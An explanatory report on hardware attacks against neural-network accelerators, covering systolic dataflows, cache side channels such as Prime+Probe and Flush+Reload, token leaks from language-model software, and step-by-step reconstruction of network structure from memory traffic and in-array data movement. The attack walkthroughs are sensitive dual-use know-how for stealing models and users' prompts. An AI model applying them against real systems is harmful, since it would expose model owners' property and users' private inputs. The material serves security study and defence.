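# How parallel arithmetic and fixed data schedules change hardware attacks on neural-network accelerators

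## How a neural-network accelerator works and what an attacker wants from it

A neural-network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that mainly does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Trainium chips do this work in data centres, and smaller accelerators do it in phones, cameras and cars. All of them handle data worth stealing or corrupting. They also draw current, emit electromagnetic radiation and exchange data with memory, and an attacker can sometimes measure or interfere with this activity.

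Security researchers developed most of these attacks on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and cryptographic chips, and accelerators differ from both. On a CPU, the data help determine which instruction runs next and which memory address it accesses. An accelerator performs thousands of multiplications at once and moves its data in an order that a compiler or controller set before the run began. This makes some familiar attacks fail and others harder, but the same regularity also creates a few weaknesses that CPUs don't have.

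### One layer, many multiplications

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines it with a set of trained numbers called weights, and produces a new array for the next layer. The arrays that pass between layers are called feature maps. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ and so on. The hardware computes this sum by repeating a multiply-accumulate (MAC) operation, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. If each row of a matrix X holds one input array and a matrix W holds the weights, the layer computes the matrix product Y = XW and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

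Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, can also be computed as matrix multiplication. The standard conversion, described in *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration* (2025), writes each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the image as a column of another. A tutorial by Pellauer, Kwon and Krishna, *Introduction to Dataflow for Deep Learning Accelerator Design*, gives the example of a layer from VGG16, an older image-recognition network, with about 590,000 weights, 803,000 inputs and 1.85 billion MACs. Each weight is therefore used in roughly 3,100 MACs. Reusing values once they have been fetched saves energy because, by the tutorial's figures, fetching two 8-bit numbers from off-chip memory takes about 100 times as much energy as multiplying them, and fetching them from a large on-chip memory takes about ten times as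 much.

Designers try to fetch a number once and use it many times. They usually arrange the chip as a grid of processing elements (PEs), small units that in most designs each perform one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per clock cycle. In a systolic array, each PE passes operands or partial sums to its neighbour every cycle, so a number that enters at the edge serves a whole row or column. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, used in its data centres since 2015, which had a grid of 256 by 256, or 65,536 MAC units. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes a chip with eight cores of 128 by 128 PEs. With the chip's most compact number formats, each PE does four multiplications per cycle, or 524,288 per cycle across the chip.

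The dataflow determines which values stay in each processing element (PE) and which move between PEs. In a weight-stationary array, each PE keeps one weight, multiplies it by the inputs that arrive from the side, adds each product to a partial sum from the PE above, and passes the sum down. In an output-stationary array, each PE keeps the running total for one output while inputs and weights move through the array. *SPMW* (2026), a programming model for designing such arrays, converts an output-stationary array into a weight-stationary one by changing what a PE stores and what it forwards.

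Pellauer and colleagues show that the choice amounts to the order of two loops. For a one-dimensional convolution with inputs i, weights w and outputs o:

```
Output-stationary                 Weight-stationary

for each output x:                for each weight s:
    for each weight s:                for each output x:
        o[x] += i[x+s] * w[s]             o[x] += i[x+s] * w[s]
```

On the left, one output stays in place until its sum is complete, while on the right, one weight stays in place until it has contributed to every output. Both orders give the same totals apart from rounding, so the designer can choose whichever moves less data.

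### Tiles and the memory around the array

The matrices in real networks do not fit in the grid, and often do not fit on the chip. The accelerator keeps most of its data in off-chip memory (DRAM outside the accelerator die), copies pieces into smaller, faster memory on the chip, and feeds the PEs from there. Google's TPU 8i, for example, has 384 MB of on-chip memory and 288 GB of off-chip memory, 750 times as much (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

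Data moves in tiles, which are blocks of a large data array that fit in on-chip memory and are transferred as a unit. According to AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, the tile that stays in one production chip's processing array can measure at most 128 by 128, and the tile that streams past it at most 128 by 512. Software must split larger multiplications into several smaller ones and, when a sum spans multiple tiles, add the partial results in a dedicated buffer.

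Software also manages the on-chip memory. A CPU's caches automatically keep recently used data nearby, so their contents depend on what the program has accessed. Accelerator designers mostly leave caches out because they take up chip area and use power, and the order of the tiles is already known at compile time. In the accelerators that *Voyager* (2025) generates, address generators fetch the next tiles into a second set of buffers while the array processes the current ones.

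How much of this traffic leaves the chip depends on the design. *MGX* (2020), a memory-protection scheme, assumes that each layer reads its weights and input feature map from off-chip memory and writes its output feature map back. The first TPU kept intermediate results in a 24 MiB buffer on the die and used 8 GiB of DRAM for weights, so an attacker watching that DRAM would have seen much less of the traffic.

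### A 4 by 4 product on a 2 by 2 array

A small layer might multiply a 4 by 4 input matrix X by a 4 by 4 weight matrix W on a 2 by 2 array of PEs. The product Y = XW needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 MACs. The compiler cuts each matrix into four 2 by 2 tiles. For X, these are X11 at top left, X12 at top right, X21 at bottom left and X22 at bottom right, and the tiles of W and Y are numbered the same way. Each output tile is the sum of two tile products. For example, Y11 = X11·W11 + X12·W21.

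Suppose that the array is weight-stationary and that the chip has room for one weight tile, one input tile and two tiles of partial sums. The traffic with off-chip memory then runs like this:

| Step | Weight tile read, then held in the PEs | Input tiles read, in order | Output tiles written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W11 | X11, X21 | none |
| 2 | W21 | X12, X22 | Y11, Y21 |
| 3 | W12 | X11, X21 | none |
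| 4 | W22 | X12, X22 | Y12, Y22 |

After step 1, the chip holds partial results for Y11 and Y21, which step 2 completes. Of the sixteen transfers in the list, four load weight tiles, eight load input tiles, and four write out output tiles.

Suppose that in step 1, X11 has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W11 has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and each PE holds the weight at its own position. In the first cycle, the 1 enters the top left PE, which computes 1 × 5 and sends 5 down. In the second cycle, the bottom left PE adds 2 × 7 and outputs 19, the first finished entry of this tile product. In the same cycle, the 1 moves right to the PE holding the 6, and the 3 enters the top left PE. The array outputs 22 and 43 in the third cycle and 50 in the fourth. Jouppi and colleagues describe this motion in the TPU as a diagonal wavefront passing through the grid.

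An output-stationary array would produce the same Y with a different list of transfers, twenty in total. It reads X11, W11, X12 and W21 to build Y11, then writes Y11. It then repeats these steps with X11, W12, X12 and W22 for Y12, with X21, W11, X22 and W21 for Y21, and with X21, W12, X22 and W22 for Y22.

If every number in X is replaced with zero, step 1 in the weight-stationary case still reads W11, X11 and X21, because the loop counters alone supply the addresses and no instruction uses a matrix entry to choose what to do next. The PEs carry out 64 multiplications by zero, and the chip writes four tiles of zeros to the same places, in the same order and at the same times. *TPU Deep Dive* criticizes the performance of systolic arrays for this reason, since they use as many cycles on zeros as on any other values.

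The cycle count depends only on the sizes of the array and the data. For an N by N weight-stationary array and a streaming tile with M columns, *SystolicAttention* (2025) gives M + 3N − 1 cycles, which includes loading the weights and staggering the data on the way in and out. On the 64 by 64 array in *Layer-wise Weight Selection*, each tile takes 128 cycles. The VGG16 layer above would break into 7,056 tile products on such an array and take about 903,000 cycles for any input image, excluding time spent waiting for memory.

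Most attacks on these chips use one of the two kinds of dependence that remain. The list of transfers depends on the shape of the layer, since a matrix with six rows needs more tiles than one with four. The numbers don't affect the order of events, but they do affect which bits switch inside the circuits, and so how much current the chip draws at each moment.

### Two properties, with exceptions

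The example shows the two features that, according to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), distinguish these chips from the usual targets of hardware attacks. The first is large-scale parallel arithmetic, and the second is "regular and predetermined data orchestration", meaning that a compiler or controller fixes data movement in advance. This analysis follows their framing.

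Designers chose both features for speed and energy, with little thought to security. Jouppi and colleagues wanted predictable response times, and argued that the TPU's deterministic execution suited this better than the caches, out-of-order execution and prefetching of CPUs and GPUs. Control logic took up 2% of the TPU's die. Newer TPUs still have little control hardware per unit of arithmetic. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, notes that this limits how much their vector operations can depend on the data.

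"Fixed in advance" holds best for dense matrix work, and a real chip can depart from it. *MGX* distinguishes static pruning, where developers delete weights before deployment and the access pattern stays the same for every input, from dynamic pruning, where the hardware skips work depending on the input, so the pattern may vary. Instruction sets also allow variation. AWS documents control instructions that include branches and addresses computed during the run, and Trainium3 adds a mode in which a table of offsets selects the data to fetch. Google's TPU 8t has a separate unit, the SparseCore, for irregular and data-dependent memory accesses. Whether a given attack applies can depend on which of these features a model uses.

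Graphics processors (GPUs) fall somewhere in between. They are programmable, and each thread has its own position in the program (*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, 2026). Hardware schedulers choose at run time which group of threads goes next, switching among up to 64 groups per core to cover waits for memory. A TPU is "generally single threaded by comparison" (*How to Think About GPUs*). But most of the work on a modern GPU consists of tiled matrix products on dedicated matrix units, with loops as regular as those in the example, so GPU results partly carry over. However, Weerasena and Mishra (2024), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, argue that attacks written for CPUs and GPUs do not transfer directly to chips whose PEs pass data to one another.

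Much of the published research concerns simpler hardware than this. In *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar surveyed work up to 2023 on stealing models through hardware, and classed 64% of it, including both attacks and defences, as concerning chips that execute serially. They observe that products for heavy workloads are mostly parallel accelerators.

### What the attacker is after

The model structure is the number, types, sizes and connections of the layers. It has commercial value, and an attacker often needs it before stealing anything else. A cryptographic chip usually runs a public, standard algorithm, so the attacker knows what to expect. Neural networks have no such standard, and Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts with no knowledge has to find the structure before going after the weights.

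The weights are the costly part of a neural network. Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. A network can have millions or billions of weights, which makes them a far larger secret than a cryptographic key of 128 or 256 bits. An attacker may settle for an approximate copy that behaves much like the original.

Users' inputs can be medical images or text typed into a chatbot. For language-model accelerators, *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists the KV cache, which stores intermediate values from the conversation so far, among the assets to protect. An attacker may not need the whole input, because if a network sorts scans by disease, the category alone is private.

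An attacker may also want to make the accelerator's outputs wrong. During inference, when a trained model answers requests, the weights stay fixed, so a single corrupted weight can affect every later answer until somebody notices, as Lee and colleagues point out. A chip that is still training a network often recovers from such an error.

The two broad methods of attack are side-channel analysis and fault injection. A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as its timing, memory addresses, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker records it and infers the secret, sometimes with statistical methods such as correlation power analysis, which looks for the guess that best predicts the measured power. Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in memory or arithmetic, for instance by disturbing the clock or supply voltage. The aim is usually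 a wrong output, but comparing faulty and correct outputs can also reveal weights.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker with access to the off-chip memory, or to the bus that connects it to the accelerator, can read unencrypted data and alter what is transferred. Encryption hides the contents, but the attacker can still see the addresses, direction and timing of transfers unless the designers take further steps. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) treats both snooping and tampering as threats here. These attacks are harder on chips with memory stacked inside the same package, because there is no exposed bus to probe. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU threat models treat such memory as trusted. The large TPUs and Trainium chips use high-bandwidth memory of this type, so bus attacks probably matter more for small devices with separate DRAM.

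An attacker at the chip can measure its power use and emissions, or disturb its clock and voltage. This usually takes physical access, which is easier to get to a camera or a drone than to a server. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) single out such edge devices for that reason and add that many have little protection against tampering.

An attacker can tamper with a chip while it is being designed or manufactured. A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone adds without the designer's knowledge. It typically stays dormant until a rare trigger so that it passes factory tests. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that a dishonest foundry or component supplier alters the MAC units so that they wear out early and start making errors after the final tests. *FINN-Tro* (2026) instead inserts its trojan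 through the software that turns a trained network into an accelerator design. Checks that the resulting hardware still matches the original model are often weak.

An attacker who shares hardware with the victim needs neither physical access nor a corrupt supplier. Cloud providers rent out GPUs and reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), and when two customers use the same device, one may be able to detect traces of the other's work. On a shared FPGA, the attacker can load a circuit that senses or disturbs the power supply, and so can measure power or inject faults remotely.

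All four positions assume that the computer hosting the accelerator has not been compromised. An attacker who controls the host's operating system can often read the model and the users' data before either reaches the accelerator. Lee and colleagues exclude this case because it requires no attack on the accelerator.

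## What a fixed schedule takes away from the attacker

Two programs on the same CPU normally can't read each other's memory, but they share its caches, and the time a read takes depends on what the caches hold. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives about 0.3 nanoseconds for a read from the fastest cache and 50 to 150 for a read from main memory. By timing its own reads, a program can work out which addresses another program has used, so a secret leaks if those addresses depend on it.

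### One table lookup on a CPU

A cache holds copies of memory in lines, typically 64 bytes long. Each line of main memory can go into only one small group of slots, called a set. When two programs use data that belong in the same set, they push each other's lines out.

Tromer and colleagues attacked AES, the standard cipher, which fast software computes with the help of tables of 256 entries. In the first round, the position of each lookup is p XOR k, where p is a byte of the message and k is a byte of the key. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose p is 00111010 and k is 01011100. The program then reads entry 01100110, which is 102 in decimal. Each entry takes four bytes, so 16 entries share a line, and entry 102 is in line 6 of the table, counting from zero. An attacker who knows p can find that line with a method called Prime+Probe:

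1. The attacker fills the cache sets that the table uses with its own data (the "prime" step).
2. The victim encrypts p. Its lookup brings line 6 of the table into the cache and pushes out one of the attacker's lines.
3. The attacker reads its own data again and times each set (the "probe" step). The set that received line 6 is slow, because the attacker's missing line has to come back from slower memory.

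The attacker now knows that the position was between 96 and 111, so its top four bits were 0110. XORing these bits with the top four bits of p, 0011, gives 0101, the top half of the key byte. The bottom half stays hidden because the attacker can't tell the 16 entries in a line apart.

An encryption makes 36 lookups in each of the main tables, so most lines end up in the cache whatever the key is. But in about 10% of encryptions, a wrong key guess predicts a line that the victim didn't use, so a few dozen clean observations are enough to rule the guess out. Lookups in the second round each depend on several key bytes and supply the remaining bits. Tromer and colleagues recovered the full 128-bit key of an encrypted Linux disk from 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds, and three seconds of analysis.

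### Branches and speculation

Branches can leak secrets through timing alone. If a program runs extra instructions only when a secret bit is 1, its running time depends on that bit. Koeune and Quisquater used such a branch to attack a careless implementation of AES. In a neural network, an obvious place for such a branch is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Lee and colleagues note that the duration of this step varies with the data on some microcontrollers.

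Speculative execution is harder for programmers to control. A modern CPU predicts which way a branch will go, runs ahead, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. However, data fetched on the wrong path can stay in the cache, where an attacker can detect it by timing memory accesses. The Spectre attacks, which Kocher and colleagues described in 2018, cause a wrong prediction that makes the victim program fetch data from an address derived from a secret.

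Such leaks have been hard to close. Intel responded to one related family of attacks by overwriting the leaky buffers whenever the CPU switched between security domains. *CacheOut* (2020) describes a way around this fix. Data leaving the fastest cache often pass back through the same buffers, so an attacker can force the data it wants out of the cache and read them from the buffers, even when the data belong to another virtual machine.

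### The same methods on an accelerator

An attacker using these methods can learn very little from an accelerator running a dense layer. In the 4 by 4 example from the previous section, the chip reads all four weights of tile W11 in the same order for every input. An attacker who saw every address would learn that the chip had used W11, which it does for any input. The layer needs every weight, whereas an AES lookup reads only one entry of a table. Prime+Probe also requires a cache that the attacker shares with the victim, but most accelerators have software-managed memory instead.

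The step that removes negative numbers doesn't need a branch either. Lee and colleagues point out that a dedicated circuit can do it in a fixed number of cycles.

Google left caches, branch prediction and speculative prefetching out of its first TPU because it wanted predictable response times. Jouppi and colleagues describe an application whose developers required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds. To stay near that limit, the CPU they tested could run at only 42% of its maximum throughput and the GPU at 37%, while the TPU reached 80%.

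The TPU's designers had only 15 months, which explains some of its regularity. They left out support for sparse matrices to save time, but gave it high priority for later designs. Hardware that skips zeros can take different amounts of time for different data, so a later chip that does this might not have the same protection against timing attacks.

### Constant-time code, and the steps that stay on the CPU

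Cryptographers get similar protection deliberately by writing constant-time code. Secret data must not determine which branch the program takes or which memory address it accesses, and programmers avoid instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they process. AES can meet these rules because its definition uses only algebra. Tromer and colleagues note that a version built from logic and arithmetic alone would be immune to their attack but slow. The speed of the version that uses lookup tables was a major reason the cipher won the competition to become the standard.

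A matrix layer avoids this trade-off between speed and safety because it uses all its weights anyway, so reading them in a fixed order doesn't slow it down.

Language models contain an exception to the fixed schedule. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and start by replacing each token with a list of numbers from a large table. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, point out that this is a matrix product. Token number t becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 at position t, and multiplying the table by that list picks out the entry for t. If a chip computed the whole product, it would read the entire table for every token, and the addresses would not depend on the text. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 99,999 out of every 100,000 multiplications would be by zero. Software therefore reads only the entry it needs, so the address depends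 on the token, which creates the same kind of leak as the AES tables.

Popular software for running language models on personal computers does this lookup on the CPU by default, even when a GPU handles the other layers. Gao and colleagues wrote a spy program that needs no special privileges. It uses Flush+Reload, which removes a line of shared memory (here, the model file) from the cache and later checks whether the victim has brought it back. The recovered outputs differed from the originals by an average of 5.2% in edit distance, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%. Prompts were harder to recover because the computer processes their tokens in parallel, which scrambles the order the attacker sees, whereas it generates output tokens one at a time.

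At the other end, the CPU has to turn each token number the model produces back into text with another table lookup. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this step that works without sharing any of the victim's data. The attack uses Flush+Reload on the shared program code to detect when a lookup happens, then Prime+Probe to see which part of the cache it affected. Many tokens leave similar traces, so the attackers sort them into groups and train a language model to reconstruct the text from the sequence of groups. The spy program has to run on the same physical core as the victim and must first learn the traces by sending its own prompts. The paper demonstrates the attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines.

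Neither attack requires control of the operating system. A perfectly regular accelerator would not stop them, because the leaks happen before the data reach it or after they leave it.

### Larger secrets and unknown algorithms

Lee and colleagues argue that accelerators are often harder targets than CPUs and cryptographic chips. Without branches that depend on the data, an accelerator leaks only coarse timing information, such as the total number of cycles for a layer. Power and electromagnetic measurements mix the activity of many processing elements, each working on different numbers. The attacker also has much more to recover and may not know which algorithm the chip is running.

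At 8 bits per weight, the VGG16 layer from the previous section holds 4.7 million bits, about 37,000 times the length of a 128-bit key, but this ratio exaggerates the difficulty of stealing the weights. Tromer and colleagues did not have to search all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, because their measurements let them recover the key in small pieces. If each weight leaked equally well, the work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. An approximate copy of the network may also be enough for a thief, who would need every bit of a key.

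Not knowing the algorithm is probably the more serious obstacle for the attacker. In the AES example, the attacker could work out four bits of the key from a slow cache set only by knowing that the position was p XOR k. Correlation power analysis requires similar knowledge, because the attacker must calculate the power consumption expected for each guess. For a neural network, the attacker may need to know the layer sizes, the number format and which weights the developers have removed. A company that uses a published network loses much of this protection, because an attacker can look up the structure.

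Lee and colleagues conclude that recovering a whole network in detail is difficult in practice. Many attackers therefore try to recover only the model structure or the category of a user's input, which take much less information to describe.

### When the program is the secret

Constant-time code hides a program's data, but anyone who can measure its execution may still learn which program is running. This does no harm with AES because the algorithm is public. With a neural network, the program the accelerator runs is largely determined by the network's structure, which the owner may also want to protect.

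A fixed schedule even helps an attacker who wants to learn the network's structure. If the order and timing of events are the same for every input, the attacker can average out the noise over many runs without knowing or choosing the inputs. The first place to look is the memory bus, where access patterns can show where one layer ends and the next begins, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

Ordinary CPUs also have this weakness. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) recovered most of the structure of two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, running on an Intel CPU. Mathematical libraries for CPUs also divide matrix products into tiles that fit in a cache. In the open-source library OpenBLAS, one function copies tiles of the first matrix into a buffer, another copies pieces of the second matrix, and a third multiplies them. The attacker's program runs on a different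 core of the same chip and monitors the library's code through the shared cache to detect when the victim calls the copying functions. It doesn't monitor the matrices themselves.

Speculation made this attack harder because, after a wrong guess at a branch, the CPU sometimes fetched the first instruction of a function that the victim had not called. Yan and colleagues therefore monitored instructions inside each function's main loop, which the CPU runs many times per call.

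An attacker can estimate the size of each matrix by counting the calls and timing the last one. On the test machine, OpenBLAS divided one dimension into tiles of 512 rows and split the remainder evenly between the last two tiles. If the attacker counts six tiles and the last takes three quarters as long as a full one, the matrix has about 4 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,816 rows.

The attacker can then work out the layer sizes from the matrix sizes. For example, a layer with 64 filters produces 64 values for each position. If the next layer is convolutional and each of its image patches contains 576 numbers, each of its filters must cover 576 / 64 = 9 positions, which makes it 3 by 3 if it is square. An unusually long gap between two matrix products suggests that the network merged the outputs of two layers there.

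For VGG-16 on OpenBLAS, Yan and colleagues reported that the attack cut the number of possible structures from over 10³⁵ to 16. The first number depends heavily on how one counts. They allowed 352 versions of each convolutional layer (32 possible numbers of filters times 11 filter sizes) and six versions of each fully connected layer, in which every output uses every input. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. When Yan and colleagues published a revised version in 2020, they counted only the network's five distinct layers, and the starting number fell to 5.4 × 10¹². The attack still left 16. The revised results also show how much depends on the library and the method:

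| Library and method | Structures left for VGG-16 | Structures left for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The 16 candidates are few enough to train and compare, at an estimated cost of about $2,000. But Intel's MKL library processes small matrices with a simpler loop that Prime+Probe could not follow, which left far too many candidates for ResNet-50. Even on OpenBLAS, the attacker gets only a range for some dimensions that are less than twice the tile size, and has to narrow it by checking which values fit the neighbouring layers. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, since the victim ran on a single thread and both programs ran under the same operating system.

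The attack revealed layer sizes but not weights or inputs. This fits the comparison with constant-time code, since a dense matrix product follows the same steps whatever numbers it multiplies, even on a CPU with caches and branch prediction. The token lookup that Gao and colleagues exploited also ran on a CPU, but its addresses depended on the text. In both cases, the attacker learned whatever determined the sequence of memory accesses.

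Yan and colleagues considered defending the library by removing its tiling, but rejected the idea because the library would then use the cache very poorly. Accelerator designers can't easily give up tiling either, since most networks are too large to fit on the chip. Without a shared cache, an attacker can't count the tiles in the same way, but the accelerator still has to load each tile from memory, and the PEs draw power when they process it.

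## Reading the model structure from memory traffic

An attacker who can probe the wires between an accelerator and its off-chip memory can record every tile the accelerator transfers. Encrypting the data hides the weights and feature maps but not the model structure. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed that an attacker who can feed inputs to an accelerator can infer a convolutional network's structure from the encrypted memory traffic.

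### What encryption leaves visible

An accelerator can encrypt the values it stores in memory, but it normally sends each address and read or write command unencrypted, because ordinary DRAM can't decrypt anything. An attacker can read these and also record the size and time of each transfer.

*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), which proposes a defence, sorts the leaked information into four quantities. In a convolutional network, a feature map is a stack of grids called channels, and each filter produces one output channel.

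| Quantity | What the attacker measures | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How often the accelerator reads the same byte | The number of output channels |
| Distance | How many bytes the accelerator transfers between writing a value and reading it back | The size of the layer |
| Time | How long the layer takes | The layer's dimensions, through the amount of arithmetic |
| Volume | How many bytes the accelerator transfers in total | The number of input channels and the size of the filters |

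The earlier 4 by 4 product shows where these numbers come from. In the weight-stationary order, the chip reads each weight tile once and each input tile twice, because W is two tiles wide. In the output-stationary order, it reads every tile of both matrices twice. An attacker can therefore infer the width of W in tiles from the counts and, in this case, the dataflow as well. The chip writes Y11 in step 2 and transfers nine more tiles before the next layer can begin, and this number would grow with a larger layer.

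### From a list of addresses to a list of layers

*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, describes the attack of Hua and colleagues in three phases. The attacker is a customer who runs the model on her own device. She records the address, type and time of every memory access without interfering.

In the first phase, the attacker divides the recorded memory traffic into layers. When the accelerator first reads an address that it wrote earlier in the same run, one layer has finished and the next has started to read its output. The number of different addresses the accelerator wrote before that point is the size of the finished layer's output. The weights are also easy to find, because the accelerator only reads them during inference.

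The second phase turns these sizes into equations. Let w be the width of a square feature map, d its number of channels and f the width of a filter. The filter moves s positions at a time (the stride), and the network may add p rows of zeros at each edge of the input (the padding). Then:

```
inputs  = w_in² × d_in
outputs = w_out² × d_out
weights = f² × d_in × d_out
w_out   = (w_in − f + 2p) / s + 1
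```

All the unknowns are whole numbers, which rules out most combinations. Pooling complicates the analysis because it shrinks a feature map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The accelerator usually pools before it writes the output, so the attacker sees the size after pooling and has to consider several ways the layer could have produced it.

Fully connected layers are simpler because they have one weight for each input-output pair. The first such layer in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it has 9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736 weights. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so it doesn't normally fit this pattern.

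In the third phase, the attacker trains every structure that fits the equations and keeps the most accurate one. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on four networks with four to eight layers, and the attack left between one and eight possible structures for each network.

The first phase works only if the feature maps go through off-chip memory. The first TPU kept them in an on-chip buffer, so an attacker watching a chip like it would see the weights arrive but no feature maps written out and read back. She would have to find the layer boundaries another way, such as from pauses in the weight traffic.

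### Two versions of one AlexNet layer

An attacker can have exact sizes and still not know the structure, as in AlexNet's second layer. The attacker knows from solving the first layer that the input is 27 by 27 with 96 channels. The recording shows 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values.

Dividing the weights by the 96 input channels gives f² × d_out = 6,400. The output size gives w_out² × d_out = 43,264. Dividing one by the other removes d_out, and the square root of the result is f / w_out = 80 / 208 = 5 / 13. The filter width must therefore be a multiple of 5 and the output width the same multiple of 13. With a whole number of channels, the possible filter widths are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Liu and colleagues limit filters to half the width of the input, which leaves only 5 and 10:

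| | 5 by 5 filters | 10 by 10 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Output written to memory | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Weights | 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 614,400 | 10 × 10 × 96 × 64 = 614,400 |
| Padding at each edge | 2 | 4 |
| Output width before pooling | 27 | 26 (no pooling) |
| MACs | 448 million | 415 million |

The version on the left is the real one. Doubling the filter width and the output width while dividing the number of channels by four leaves both volumes unchanged.

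The attack also uses timing, which can rule out other possibilities. For example, 5 by 5 filters with a stride of two, a padding of one and no pooling would also produce a 13 by 13 output. But that layer would need only about 104 million MACs, so it should finish much sooner than either version in the table. Those two versions differ by about 8%, which may be too little to tell them apart without a very good model of the chip's speed.

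The third layer doesn't distinguish the two possibilities either. It has 3 by 3 filters if its input is 13 by 13 with 256 channels, or 6 by 6 filters with a stride of two if its input is 26 by 26 with 64 channels. Both versions have 884,736 weights, write a 13 by 13 output with 384 channels and need the same number of MACs. The two possibilities are identical from the fourth layer on, because that layer receives the same input in both cases.

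Hua and colleagues found two possible versions of AlexNet's first layer, two of the second and third layers as a pair, one of the fourth and six of the fifth. This leaves 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 = 24 possible structures for the whole network.

They trained all 24 candidate structures, which correctly classified between 46.5% and 58.8% of images on the first guess. The original structure reached 57.3%, and three of the others did better. An attacker who kept the most accurate candidate would therefore get a slightly more accurate network than the victim's, but with a different structure. This would suit a thief who wants a working product. An attacker who planned to extract the weights next would need the true structure, and choosing by accuracy alone would give them the wrong one.

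An attacker who knows how people usually design networks can discard unlikely candidates before training anything. Designers rarely choose filters with an even width, so an attacker would probably try the 5 by 5 version first. Shrivastava and Sarangi make a similar point about layer sizes, which in current networks are mostly a large square multiplied by a smaller number.

### Networks with branches and repeated parts

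SqueezeNet, a network with about AlexNet's accuracy and one-fiftieth of its weights, is harder to reconstruct because its layers don't form a simple chain. In each of its eight "fire modules", one small convolutional layer feeds two others. The version Hua and colleagues studied also has three bypass paths, which carry a module's output past the next module and add it to a later result.

Branches and bypasses also appear in the memory traffic. If two layers read the same region, the network branches there. If the accelerator reads two regions that it wrote at different times and writes their sum, it has reached the end of a bypass.

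Hua and colleagues found nine possible structures for the first layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last convolutional layer, with 329 valid combinations. An attacker who assumes that all eight fire modules have the same structure is left with only nine combinations.

The attacker can drop weak candidates without training them fully. The nine candidates already differed clearly in accuracy after three passes through the training data, whereas SqueezeNet's original training took around 70.

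This example relies mostly on the assumption that the modules are identical. The assumption is reasonable because designers of deep networks usually repeat a few building blocks. It should also help with language models, which consist largely of one repeated block, although Hua and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

### Watching data move inside the array

Weerasena and Mishra's attack reduces the candidates to one by counting the reads and writes between the on-chip buffer and the PEs in each clock cycle. The dataflow determines when the array loads a new value and when it reuses an old one, so these counts contain information that the totals on the memory bus don't.

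One of their weight-stationary designs has four rows of 12 PEs, and each row works on a different filter. For AlexNet's second layer, the attacker again starts from the 614,400 weights, which allow filter widths of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 40 and 80. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. In the first cycle, the array reads 40 weights and 10 inputs. All four rows share the same inputs, so each row is using 10 of its PEs. The design places only whole filter rows in the PEs, so a filter width up to 10 has to divide 10. This removes 4 and 8.
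2. The attacker waits until the array again reads 10 new inputs at once, which happens when it starts the next row of the output. The number of cycles in between gives an output width of 27.
3. In the second cycle, the array reads only two new inputs, because the PEs pass the other eight to their neighbours. With 5 by 5 filters, a row of PEs holds weights for two channels, so each channel needs one new input and the stride is one. With 10 by 10 filters, there is room for only one channel, so the stride would have to be two.
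4. For 10 by 10 filters with a stride of two, an output width of 27 would require a padding of 17.5, which is impossible. The wider filters also require fractional padding, and a width of 2 gives a fractional stride.

This leaves 5 by 5 filters. As a final check, 27 × 27 × 256 is 186,624, which matches the number of finished outputs the array wrote.

An attacker on the memory bus can't do this, partly because pooling reduces the output's width from 27 to 13 before the output leaves the chip.

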